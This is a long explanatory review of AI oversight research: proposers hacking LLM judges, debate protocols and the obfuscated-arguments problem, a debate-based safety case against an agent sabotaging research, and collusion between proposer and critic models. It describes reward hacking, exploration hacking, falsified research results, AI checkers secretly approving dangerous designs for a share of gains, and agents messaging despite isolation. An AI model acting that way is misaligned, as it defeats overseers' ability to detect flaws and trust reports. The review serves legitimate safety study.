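Two simpler attempts to prevent hacking made it worse. In the first, the judge compared two solutions and rewarded the one it preferred. Pairwise comparison had often helped GPT-5 choose among chatbot answers in Landesberg's tests, but here the proposer hacked the judge faster than in the baseline because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. In the second, the proposer had to write its solution as short numbered steps that the judge could check one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster. The researchers suspect that keeping to the format distracted the proposer from the mathematics.

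### Is hacking worst when the judge is weaker?

Kenton and colleagues write that reward hacking worsens "precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy", where the policy is the model in training. Their data support the narrower claim that, with the same proposer, a weaker judge led to faster hacking. Both judges they tested were weaker than the trained proposer.

At the start, the standard judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems, slightly more than the untrained proposer, but the proposer soon overtook it. In the baseline, the judge's MCC then declined as the proposer's lead grew. This fits the claim, but the proposer also had more time to discover the judge's weaknesses, and accuracy later fell while hacking continued. Results with the weakened judge don't separate the explanations either, because switching off its reasoning both increased the proposer's lead and reduced the judge's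 ability to check a solution. Wang's comparison of 12 pairings left the same question open.

Other experiments show that hacking doesn't require a weaker judge. Zhou's proposer learned to fool a copy of itself. In the prover-verifier games, judges with roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the proposer's pretraining computation became more robust over later rounds, but a judge of the same size as the proposer did not. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a proposer can more easily predict the mistakes of a judge that resembles it, although poorly chosen training settings could also explain the failure. A stronger judge from the same family might therefore help less than one would expect from its problem-solving score. Testing this would require training the same proposer against both weaker and stronger judges, including some from other model families.

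## Arguments whose flaws no critic can locate

Trained critics sometimes bluff, and judges sometimes ignore good objections. Theorists have asked what a weak judge could learn from a debate in which both models argue as well as possible. The first results were encouraging, but they relied on the assumption that a critic can find a flaw whenever there is one. This assumption can fail when an argument is long, because both models may be able to determine that the conclusion is false without either being able to identify which step is wrong.

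### What perfect debaters could achieve

The 2018 proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei depends on lies being easier to refute than to tell, in which case a model trained to win does best by telling the truth. They say that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

"AI safety via debate" examines how far debate could extend a judge's reach by replacing the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, which means roughly that it stays fast as questions get longer. By itself, the program can answer only questions it can solve quickly. If a model gives it a solution, it can also handle puzzles such as sudoku, whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. If two models debate in front of it for enough turns, and both play perfectly, it can decide every question in a class called PSPACE. A computer can answer these questions with a moderate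 amount of memory, but may need an astronomical amount of time. One example is who wins a perfectly played game of Go with a limited number of turns.

For example, suppose the proposer says how many primes there are below a billion and how many lie in the lower half of that range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and the critic points to that half. The proposer then splits that half in the same way. After about 30 rounds only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. A proposer that started with the wrong total loses, and the judge only has to do addition and one primality check.

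However, the critic has to know which half contains the wrong count, and it may have to count the primes itself to find out. The theorem allows for this by assuming that both models have unlimited computing power. It also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake applying its rule. Irving and colleagues describe the result as an analogy and don't expect real models to reach all of PSPACE.

Under similar assumptions, the judge needs to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider a calculation made of elementary steps with two inputs each. The proposer writes down the result of every step, and the critic gives the number of a step whose result is wrong. If there are about a million steps, the judge reads 20 bits for the step's number and one bit each for its result and two inputs, 23 in total. The researchers prove that similarly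 little reading is enough for every question that efficient debate can decide. However, they assume all-powerful debaters, so the result doesn't show how much work the critic must do.

### The obfuscated-arguments problem

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates between people about physics problems. Barnes and Christiano changed the rules several times to stop dishonest tactics, such as using an ambiguous term and later choosing whichever meaning was convenient. To counter that tactic, they added cross-examination, which lets the opponent question a copy of the debater that doesn't know what happened later in the debate. But they found no remedy for obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a fatal error that neither side can locate.

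Suppose a proposer supports a false conclusion with 100 claims, exactly one of which is false. The conclusion follows only if all of them are true. Settling any one claim would take a long argument, and neither model can identify the false one. A critic that has to name it can only guess, so it succeeds 1 time in 100. The proposer wins the other 99 times, and training on the results would make such arguments more common.

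The judge can't just take the critic's word that an argument contains an error, because a critic can say the same about a correct argument. Whether the argument is flawed or correct, the judge sees a long argument, a proposer that defends it, and a critic that objects but can't say where it fails. Almost any claim the judge checks turns out to be true. A judge that sides with the proposer will accept obfuscated arguments, and one that sides with the critic will reject long arguments that are correct.

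Checking more claims raises the chance of finding the false one only slowly. A judge has to examine 95 of the 100 to have a 95% chance of finding it. If the judge also wrongly faults a true claim 1% of the time, a correct argument has only a 38% chance of surviving 95 checks. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes the same trade-off for human checkers in general, where each extra check guards against false claims but adds another chance of rejecting a true one.

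Debaters can construct an obfuscated argument without knowing where its error is. In Barnes and Christiano's recipe, the debater picks a claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that this claim supports the answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

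Barnes and Christiano's simplest example is about RSA-2048, a number that fast tests show isn't prime but that is too large to factor with known methods. A dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one claim is false, but an opponent that could identify the false claim for every X could also factor RSA-2048. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this would fool a judge, since the opponent could explain why nobody should expect it to find the error. The physics arguments worried them more because they looked like honest ones. Honest arguments were also long. Two had about 30 claims each with less than half the argument written out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a final claim to favour the honest side.

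These debates were between people, and the rules already blocked easier tricks. In free-form debates, the tactic was less clearly useful because dishonest debaters could be vague or change the subject instead. It is therefore uncertain how often models would use the tactic in training, but a better critic makes it more likely by removing easier ways to win.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only when a random search would probably find a flaw if one exists. This holds if the argument is short compared with the computing power available for training, or if it remains correct unless many of its claims are false. They believe many important decisions meet neither condition. An expert can be justifiably confident in an answer, for example from long experience, without being able to write out an argument a layperson could check.

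### Writing out the whole argument

One reply is to make the proposer write out the whole argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires the argument to consist of steps that a person could judge. If the 100 claims take 50 such steps each, the critic reads all 5,000, predicts how a person would judge each one, and names a step that fails. A person then checks only that step. The critic no longer has to guess, because each step is easy to assess and the critic has time to assess them all.

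The honest side can provably always win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument, so a person checking a long legal contract would need to look at only a fixed number of sentences. The guarantee can also cover human judgments that vary randomly.

Requiring the proposer to justify every step in advance defeats the dishonest argument about RSA-2048, because the proposer would have to write out an impossibly long search to show that the number has no factor below X. But the requirement also rules out correct answers that a model can't justify in full, such as those it reaches by recognising a pattern. Even when a full justification exists, writing it out can take a lot of work. A model that writes software would have to explain why every piece of the code works before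 the critic had asked about any of it.

### Making the proposer find the error

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the short debate and change who has to locate the error. An estimator takes the critic's place and only has to say how likely the proposer's claims are to be true:

1. The proposer answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes.
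2. The proposer breaks the question down into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The proposer chooses a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong, and says whether the probability is too high or too low.
5. The two models repeat steps 2 to 4 for that subclaim, and so on, until a person can judge the claim that is left.

The proposer gains in proportion to the estimator's error if it correctly says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and loses if it is wrong. In the last round, the human judgment shows the error. In earlier rounds, the protocol compares the estimator's probability for a claim with the one implied by its probabilities for the subclaims. The proposer also gets a small reward at the start if its answer agrees with the estimator's first estimate, which gives it a reason to answer correctly once the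 estimates are good.

For the false 100-claim argument, the estimator can assume that exactly one claim is false and that each is equally likely to be false. Every claim then has a probability of 99%, but the conclusion has a probability of 0% because it requires all 100 to be true. Suppose the proposer picks a claim at random and challenges the 99% estimate as too low. It gains 0.01 if the claim is true, which happens 99% of the time, and loses 0.99 if the claim is false. Its average gain is zero, and to do better it would have to know which claim is false.

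Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any proposer there is an estimator whose probabilities the proposer can't, on average, distinguish from the truth. The estimator needs more computing power than the proposer, but only by a limited factor. Their method of constructing the estimator uses the true answers, so it can't be run in practice, and training would have to find such an estimator another way. Their upper limit on the estimator's size contains the factor 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims in a round. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and over a billion for ten, so the 100 claims would have to come in small groups.

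#### When one wrong claim changes the conclusion

The same estimates would also defeat a correct argument. If all 100 claims are true but the estimator assigns 100% probability to exactly one being false, it is completely wrong about the conclusion but only 1 percentage point off on each claim. An honest proposer can gain only 0.01 by pointing this out, barely more than the dishonest proposer's average of zero. Such a small difference would be hard to detect in training.

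The guarantee for honest proposers therefore depends on a stability condition. An argument is ρ-stable if the following holds for every ε: when each subclaim's answer changes with a probability of at most ε, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most

ρ × ε

In the 100-claim argument, making one random claim false always changes the conclusion, but each claim has only a 1 in 100 chance of being the one changed, so ρ is 100. Now suppose 60 of 90 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies support it. At least 15 of the 60 would have to be wrong to overturn this. If 15 of them are wrong at random, each has a 1 in 4 chance of being wrong, so ρ is only 4.

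The protocol rejects even a correct answer if the proposer has no stable argument for it. False answers still lose, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that instability makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. The proposer needs only one stable argument, and the researchers expect such arguments to be common in empirical science and law, where people combine many uncertain pieces of evidence. Mathematical proofs are different because a single wrong step can invalidate a proof. The researchers suggest having a computer check proofs and reserving debate for less exact claims.

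An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects the definition but leaves open how to turn the protocol into practical training experiments with language models.

#### A simpler protocol and a lower limit

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses the same condition in a simpler way. The proposer breaks its claim into subclaims and says which are true. If the argument is less stable than the rules allow, the proposer loses at once. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the proposer has to defend it, so the critic doesn't need to know which subclaims are false. In the drug example, if most studies don't support the drug, at least 15 of the 60 that the proposer counts in favour must be misreported, so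 a random pick finds one at least a quarter of the time.

If subclaims are themselves split into subclaims, down to d levels, the critic exposes a false conclusion with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, and about 190 debates give a 95% chance of success. If each claim had 90 subclaims, checking every branch would involve 729,000 final claims. The guarantee holds for every question, whereas prover-estimator debate offers one only on average. Honest play is also the best strategy against any opponent, which Li and colleagues expect to make training more stable.

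They also prove that no other protocol can do much better as long as human judgment is a black box, meaning that the models can ask for verdicts but can't analyse how people reach them. For an argument that depends on 100 separate claims, the critic and the judge must together settle at least 90 to be right 95% of the time. Better rules can move this work from the judge to the critic but can't remove it. In the 2023 protocol, for example, a person checks one step because the critic has already assessed all the others.

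A critic isn't always necessary. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) offers guarantees with a single model. As Li and colleagues summarise it, the method works if the result would stay the same even if a small share of the human judgments were wrong, or if those judgments have a special algebraic structure. When the first condition holds, checking takes little effort mainly because the argument is robust, whether or not the model has an opponent.

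### What must hold beyond a good protocol

A developer would need more than a theorem about the rules. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what else is missing. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an agent that does AI research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection, perhaps for 12 hours at a time, and returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The case depends on four claims:

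1. Training has made the agent good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game gives correct answers most of the time.
3. The agent doesn't become much less honest once it is in use.
4. The setting can tolerate the errors that remain.

The theorems apply to models that play almost optimally, which training may never produce. Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain arguments so that training can't reinforce them. They suggest freezing the proposer and training the critic further. If the proposer's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that it wasn't holding back, but they don't yet know how to guarantee this. A plateau in training isn't enough, since the proposer in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues levelled off below the accuracy reached with the answer key.

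The second claim requires a protocol that prevents obfuscated arguments, stable arguments for most relevant questions, and good human judgment. Random mistakes by judges should average out during training, but debaters can learn to exploit systematic ones. The model that imitates human judges to save their time must also be accurate. Even a debate that explored every possible argument could miss the truth. For example, researchers may have a sense of which project is promising but be unable to defend it in small deductive steps. A term can also change its meaning between subclaims without the judge noticing, and prover-estimator debate doesn't include the cross-examination that Barnes and Christiano used to counter this problem.

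*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines the assumption about judges. It varies the style of the speeches while holding the evidence and conclusions fixed, which separates the effect of presentation from that of the facts. Its title indicates that the conclusion is unfavourable to debate. Debaters can also play well without being honest, as the critic's quibbles in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues showed.

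To support the third claim, Buhl and colleagues would keep debating the agent's answers and retraining it while it is in use. The fourth claim requires the setting to withstand any remaining errors, even in the worst case. If the agent makes 10,000 decisions between updates and 1% are wrong, a hostile agent could place those 100 errors where they do the most harm. The argument therefore doesn't cover decisions where one mistake could be disastrous. The researchers would also check each final paper with several debates and use it only if it passed them all.

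Buhl and colleagues say that nobody can yet make a strong safety argument on this basis. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more broadly because they mostly justify a finished system at deployment, whereas established safety-critical industries use safety cases to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. The debate sketch partly addresses this criticism because it includes continued training and checking of the agent in use, but it concentrates on a single hazard, sabotaged research.

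## Collusion between proposers and critics

Collusion is coordination between proposer and critic to pass a proposal that the critic should have rejected. The theorems about debate assume that both models try to win. If the critic sees a fatal flaw and keeps quiet, the debate won't reveal it to the judge, however good the protocol. People disagree about whether very capable models would collude by default, and no experiment can settle this yet because the models in question are far more capable than today's. Researchers have measured two more ordinary reasons why a critic may let a flaw through. It may make the same mistakes as the proposer, or it may favour text like its own.

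### What a critic gains from silence

Suppose each proposal is worth one point, which goes to the proposer if the judge accepts the proposal and to the critic if the judge rejects it. The contest is then in effect zero-sum. If a proposal is flawed and the critic can convince the judge of this 70% of the time, reporting the flaw earns the critic 0.7 points on average, while staying silent earns it nothing.

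The two models also gain nothing by trading favours. Suppose they swap roles for a second flawed proposal. If both keep quiet, each earns 1 point as proposer and 0 as critic. If both report what they see, each expects 0.3 points as proposer and 0.7 as critic, which also adds up to 1.

Penalising failed objections, the remedy for invented flaws discussed earlier, can give models a reason to collude that a strictly zero-sum score would not. If the critic loses a point whenever the judge dismisses its objection, reporting a real flaw earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. Over two rounds in which the models swap roles, each expects 0.7 points if both report flaws honestly, but gets 1 point if both keep quiet. Either could gain 0.4 points in a single round by reporting the other's flaw, so collusion works only if they meet repeatedly and remember how the other behaved.

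When the proposer and critic have a zero-sum score, any motive to collude has to come from outside it. The two models might share an aim, such as wanting a certain plan to go ahead, or the proposer might be able to offer the critic some later benefit. Training has so far pushed critics away from collusion. The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained came to attack even correct solutions, although it was the same model as the proposer, so being the same model was not enough to make it withhold criticism. But a model with other aims might accept a lower score to pursue them.

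### Drexler's conditions

A common objection to using AI systems to check one another is that superintelligent systems, meaning systems far more capable than people, would collude. Drexler, whose open agency model depends on such checks, disputed this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), in a 2022 post adapted from it, and in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. He considers question-answering systems, any of which might try to deceive, and assumes that developers control what information each one receives. He lists conditions that make collusion fragile and argues that developers would choose most of them anyway, because they also improve the answers.

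Collusion is harder with many participants, provided that a single defector can spoil it. A developer could ensure this by rejecting every proposal to which even one critic objects, but if each of ten critics independently objects to 5% of correct proposals, together they block 40% of them. A majority vote would block far fewer, but would let a colluding majority pass anything. Relying on a single defector works best when the judge can check objections, because the judge can then act on one honest critic's objection and dismiss mistaken ones.

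Drexler also wants the systems to differ in training, knowledge and objectives. Many existing systems don't meet this condition, because one model serves as both proposer and critic. Some readers of the 2022 post objected that copies of a model might cooperate, and that language models all learn from much the same text. Drexler replied that a system may have to treat several copies as a single source of information. He would also withhold knowledge of the wider situation, so that a critic couldn't tell which other systems were involved or what they were likely to do. Withholding this knowledge is easier when the critic reviews short programs than when it reviews research plans, because judging a research plan may require much of it.

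Developers should limit communication between systems to a few deliberately chosen channels. They can't close every channel, because the critic has to read the proposal, which could contain an offer to collude. They may also fail to close channels they meant to close. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages during an evaluation.

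If the models are fixed and treat each proposal as a one-off decision, a critic that keeps quiet can't have the favour returned later, which rules out the bargain in the role-swapping example. Training reuses the same models thousands of times, but each update usually depends only on the score of the current debate, so it doesn't reward favours returned in another debate. This argument doesn't apply to agents that keep notes and work together for weeks, because they have the kind of shared history that Drexler wants to avoid.

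The last condition is that critics have objectives opposed to the proposers'. A zero-sum score meets this condition, but it also rewards critics for inventing flaws, so a system that relies on opposed objectives needs a judge that can dismiss false objections.

Drexler claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so pointing to one that fails doesn't refute him. One reader replied that people choosing what to work on also need to know how likely an approach is to succeed, and Drexler agreed that they should weigh this. His argument rebuts the claim that collusion is inevitable, but a developer would still have to test whether a particular system meets each of the conditions for preventing it.

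### Yudkowsky's objection

In the 2022 essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the natural outcome among 20 superintelligences with different goals is that they cooperate with one another but not with humanity. People would be left out because they can't reason reliably about the systems' code, and so can't join agreements that depend on such reasoning.

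In his main example, one system designs molecular machines and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples. A second system checks the designs and secretly wants paperclips. The designer commits to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets its designs through. If the checker can verify this commitment, it does better by approving a dangerous design than by reporting it. The designer doesn't need to know what the checker wants or have a private channel to it. In a simpler version, the design contains the code for a new superintelligence that would divide the universe between the two systems, and a sufficiently capable checker can see this by reading the design.

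The example shows why a zero-sum score may not be enough. Suppose the checker earns 0.7 points for reporting the flaw, but its share of the gains from colluding would be worth 1,000 points to it. The checker then does better by approving even if it thinks there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the bargain will be kept, because its expected gain is 1 point. The two systems need less trust to collude as the gains grow.

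However, the argument assumes that both systems have goals that reach far beyond the task, and that the approved proposal gives them enough power to have something to share, which a bug fix normally doesn't. The designer also needs a reason to keep its word, so Yudkowsky assumes that the checker can verify the commitment, which he says rules out human-level intelligences. His argument therefore concerns systems much more capable than the models in the experiments described so far, and it doesn't predict that current critics will collude with proposers.

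Drexler rejects the premise about goals. He sees intelligence as a property, like the capacity to solve problems, and thinks a system can be highly intelligent without being an agent that wants anything. He pointed to language models, which are trained to predict text. That described the models of 2022 better than current ones, which developers also train with reinforcement learning to complete long tasks. This training doesn't show that a model has goals like those in Yudkowsky's example, but the prediction objective is no longer a strong reason to rule them out.

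Yudkowsky accepted that relatively weak systems might fail to cooperate, but asked what anyone could do with them that would stop stronger systems from causing a catastrophe soon afterwards. Drexler answered that they could do engineering design, strategic planning and mock attacks on planned defences, to help build a world that is hard to attack. Much of their disagreement is about whether a system can be useful enough to prevent such a catastrophe without also being able to coordinate. Choosing among programs, proofs or experiments is useful at a much lower level of capability, where both accept that critics might work.

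#### A pair or an ensemble

One participant in the online discussion found Drexler convincing about large, carefully designed ensembles, but agreed with Yudkowsky about unconstrained two-player games such as debate. In those games, the participant thought, the probability of collusion would approach 1 as the players became superintelligent.

Collusion seems harder in an ensemble of critics than in a debate between two AIs, though it is less clear that an ensemble would reliably prevent it. Two debaters need only agree with each other, and nobody else is in a position to expose them. In an ensemble where any critic can expose a flaw, the proposer has to win over every critic. The number of critics matters less than whether their aims vary independently. If each of ten critics independently had a 10% chance of wanting nothing the proposer could offer, there would be a 65% chance of having at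 least one such critic. But if all ten came out of the same training with the same aims, they would be about as easy to win over as one.

The same participant also favoured algorithms that guarantee the answer is correct and use models only to suggest where to search. Colluding models could slow down such a search but couldn't get a wrong answer accepted. Proof checkers give the same protection in mathematics, but neither method is available for most plans.

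### Ten critics with a common cause

Critics can all keep quiet without any agreement between them. Suppose ten critics read a flawed proposal and each independently reports the flaw with probability 0.3. All ten stay silent with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Now suppose that in 20% of cases a common cause silences all of them, and that otherwise they behave as before. The probability becomes

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.22

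Adding critics barely helps. Twenty independent critics would all stay silent less than 0.1% of the time, but with the common cause they all stay silent just over 20% of the time. The common cause also lowers each critic's chance of reporting the flaw from 30% to 24%, but this accounts for little of the silence. Even if the critics reported more often when the common cause was absent, so that each one's overall rate was still 30%, all ten would be silent 21% of the time.

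This danger can exist even when the average correlation is low. In the example, the correlation between any two critics' reports is about 0.08. The formula Kohli used for panels of judges treats twenty such critics as equivalent to eight independent ones. Eight independent critics with a 24% reporting rate would all stay silent 11% of the time, about half the actual rate in the example. A developer should therefore also measure how often all the critics miss the same flaw.

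In Kohli's data, nine judges were each wrong on 28–36% of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been expected to be wrong together on fewer than one item, but they were all wrong on 51. In about half of those 51, the judges saw a contradiction where most people saw none. Collusion is not a plausible explanation, because the judges answered separately and had no proposer to help.

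Several critics might fail to report the same flaw because they share a blind spot, because none of them received a relevant document, or because they agreed to keep quiet. The chance that they all fail is calculated the same way in each case, but the remedies differ, so it is useful to know the cause. A critic with a blind spot misses the flaw regardless of who wrote the proposal or what depends on the verdict. A critic that favours text like its own finds the flaw more easily in text unlike its own. A colluding critic can find the flaw but keeps quiet when it expects to gain from doing so.

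### Models that make the same mistakes

Blind spots are more dangerous if models share them, and Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how far they do. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure, called CAPA, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

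For example, suppose two models each answer 80% of five-option questions correctly. If their answers were otherwise unrelated, both would be right on 64% of questions and would pick the same wrong option on another 1%, for a chance agreement of 65%. If they actually agree on 79%, CAPA is (0.79 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or 0.4. The full measure uses the probabilities the models give to each option instead of only their top choices. It is 0 for unrelated models and approaches 1 for models that make the same mistakes with the same confidence.

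Goel and colleagues then tested whether judges favour similar models. They put 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard benchmark covering 14 fields, to 39 models, both with and without answer options. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the free-form answers as right or wrong without seeing the correct answer. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

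Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation reflects accuracy, because more accurate models are also more similar to a good judge. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Even these figures may overstate the bias, because the control used multiple-choice accuracy, and Goel and colleagues note that the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models did unusually well on free-form answers. Five of the nine judges came from those two families, so some of the higher scores they gave related models may have been deserved.

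In an analysis of 130 models, more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. If it continues, better critics will be more likely to miss the same flaws as better proposers. The analysis is correlational and covers only multiple-choice tests and models available by early 2025.

#### Current frontier models

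The newer paper *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test for judges. Each model picked the better answer 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. Frontier models from different companies shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did. Choosing a critic from another company may therefore add less diversity than Drexler's argument needs.

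Wrong labels in the benchmark might explain part of the 0.56 correlation. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong, and each judge independently makes a real error on 4% of pairs. Good judges will then disagree with the same wrong labels, and these disagreements will look like shared errors. Each judge would appear 92% accurate, and the apparent correlation between two judges would be about 0.46, even though their real errors are independent. The rate of wrong labels is unknown, so 0.56 is better read as an upper estimate.

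The errors of frontier models and small open-weight models were only weakly correlated, at 0.07 on average. Adding five small judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges alone, because the small judges were much less accurate. On a second test, of answer safety, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. A weak critic might be more useful if it only pointed out flaws for a stronger judge to check, since its mistakes wouldn't count as votes.

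### Judges and their own writing

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers more highly than they deserve. It can look like collusion when the critic and the proposer are the same model. According to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), researchers disagree about the cause. Some link it to models recognising their own text, and others to a preference for text the model can easily predict. There is also doubt about whether most of the measured effect is a bias.

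A judge may vote for its own wrong answer because the question is hard. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separated this from self-preference in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They took cases where the judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's and replaced it with an equally wrong answer by another model. If the judge votes for the replacement just as often, authorship doesn't explain its vote. They repeated four earlier studies this way, with 16 models and nine datasets. About 90% of the measured self-preference disappeared, and only about half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant.

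On a reading test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers a 35% chance of being better and other models' wrong answers nearly 29%, which leaves about 6.5 points for self-preference. On a set of general requests, self-preference was around zero for Qwen2.5 models of up to 3 billion parameters, 5 points at 7 billion, 9 at 14 billion and 12 at 32 billion. The larger models voted for their own inferior answers less often overall, but authorship explained more of the votes they did give them. This is only weak evidence that self-preference grows with capability, because it comes from one model family on one dataset.

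The control cannot rule out every other explanation. A model that answered wrongly because of a false belief will probably still hold that belief when it judges, but it may not share the false belief behind another model's mistake. Some of the remaining self-preference could therefore be correlated error.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested whether AI judges favor answers from other models in their own family. Models from four open-weight families answered 194 prompts, and a judge from each family compared every pair of answers in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge saw its own answers. On average, a family's answers got 6.7 percentage points more support from the judge in that family than from the other three judges, with a range from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. Yi's answers, for instance, got 49.7% support from the Yi judge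 and 42.1% from the others.

Holding the answers fixed in this way was important. A simpler calculation, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families, made Qwen look very biased (16 points) and Yi look unbiased because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's were the worst.

Familiarity may explain much of the judges' preference for answers from their own model family. Judges found text from their own family more predictable, and when Awuni and colleagues controlled for this, the effect of shared family shrank by 61%. They don't claim that predictability causes the preference. Swapping the order of the two answers changed the winner in 55% of cases, which made order a bigger problem than authorship. The judges tested were 2024 models, and current ones may be more consistent.

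Hiding which model wrote each answer does little to stop AI judges from favoring their own. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that all eight judges ranked their own answers to medical questions higher than outside judges did, and seven still did so without a scoring rubric. Telling the judges who had written each answer reduced the effect by about 8%. The paper compared the judges' rankings with those of other models, not with medical outcomes, so a judge that disagreed with the others could occasionally be right.

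Self-preference matters most when proposals from different models compete, or when a judge accepts or rejects each proposal separately. In best-of-n with a single proposer, every candidate has the same author, so a fixed bonus for that author leaves the ranking unchanged. A preference for predictable text could still affect the choice, because candidates differ in predictability. It would favour conventional proposals, which is a particular drawback when the aim is to find a good new idea.

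## Choosing among research ideas and other open-ended proposals

A research idea can take months to test, so anyone with a hundred ideas has to choose among them before most have been tested. Other tasks, such as answering a patient's open question, have no single correct answer to compare proposals against. Developers have turned to AI critics and judges in both cases, but it is hard to tell whether these systems choose well.

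### Co-Scientist's tournament

Google's Co-Scientist proposes and ranks research hypotheses. As Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, a scientist states a goal in ordinary language and several agents, all running on Gemini 2.0, work on it:

1. A generation agent reads the literature and writes hypotheses, sometimes by simulating a debate among experts.
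2. A reflection agent acts as critic. It discards plainly flawed hypotheses, reviews the rest with the help of web searches, and splits each hypothesis into assumptions that it checks separately.
3. A ranking agent acts as judge and compares hypotheses in pairs. It simulates a debate of several turns for the leading hypotheses and makes a quicker comparison for the others.
4. An evolution agent combines, simplifies or rewrites the leaders. The new versions compete against the originals, so a bad revision doesn't replace a good hypothesis.
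5. A meta-review agent summarises criticisms that keep recurring and adds the summary to the other agents' instructions.

The ranking uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. Every hypothesis starts at 1200 points, gains points when it wins a comparison and loses points when it loses one. Under the usual formula, a hypothesis rated 200 points above another should win about 76% of their comparisons. Since the ranking agent picks the winner of each comparison, the rating measures how highly that agent ranks a hypothesis against the others.

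Across 203 research goals, hypotheses from late in a run had higher ratings than early ones, and on 15 goals set by biomedical experts the ratings showed no sign of levelling off. But in experiments by Gao and colleagues, proxy scores also kept rising long after true quality had begun to fall. Gottweis and colleagues caution that the ratings are not based on independent ground truth. The meta-review step adds to the concern because it passes the critic's common objections to the proposer, though the generation agent uses this feedback selectively to avoid overfitting to it.

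#### Checks from outside the tournament

For 11 of the goals, the experts who had set them ranked the output of Co-Scientist and three ordinary models without knowing which was which. Co-Scientist did best, with an average rank of 2.36. Random ranking would average 2.5, and with 11 goals, chance could easily produce this difference. The comparison was also between systems, so it doesn't show whether Co-Scientist's top hypothesis for a goal was better than its twentieth, which is what its ranking is supposed to establish.

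Some tests of the reflection agent did use known answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its reviews separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Web search barely changed this score, but it greatly improved the agent's judgments of novelty. The agent gave already published ideas an average novelty score of 6.1 out of 10 without search and 2.4 with it. A critic with search is therefore much better at rejecting old ideas, but no better at recognising which new ones are true.

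The strongest evidence comes from laboratory tests. Oncologists received 30 of Co-Scientist's top-ranked suggestions for using existing drugs against acute myeloid leukaemia and picked five to test, three of which inhibited leukaemia cells. In a second round, Co-Scientist was limited to drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against the disease. Experts chose three, and one of them, KIRA6, had a clear effect. It was 18 times more potent against one leukaemia cell line than against a non-leukaemia control, but two other leukaemia lines were less sensitive than the control. In a study of liver scarring, drugs aimed at two of three suggested targets worked in miniature lab-grown livers. Co-Scientist's top-ranked explanation of how certain genetic elements spread between bacteria matched another team's then-unpublished discovery.

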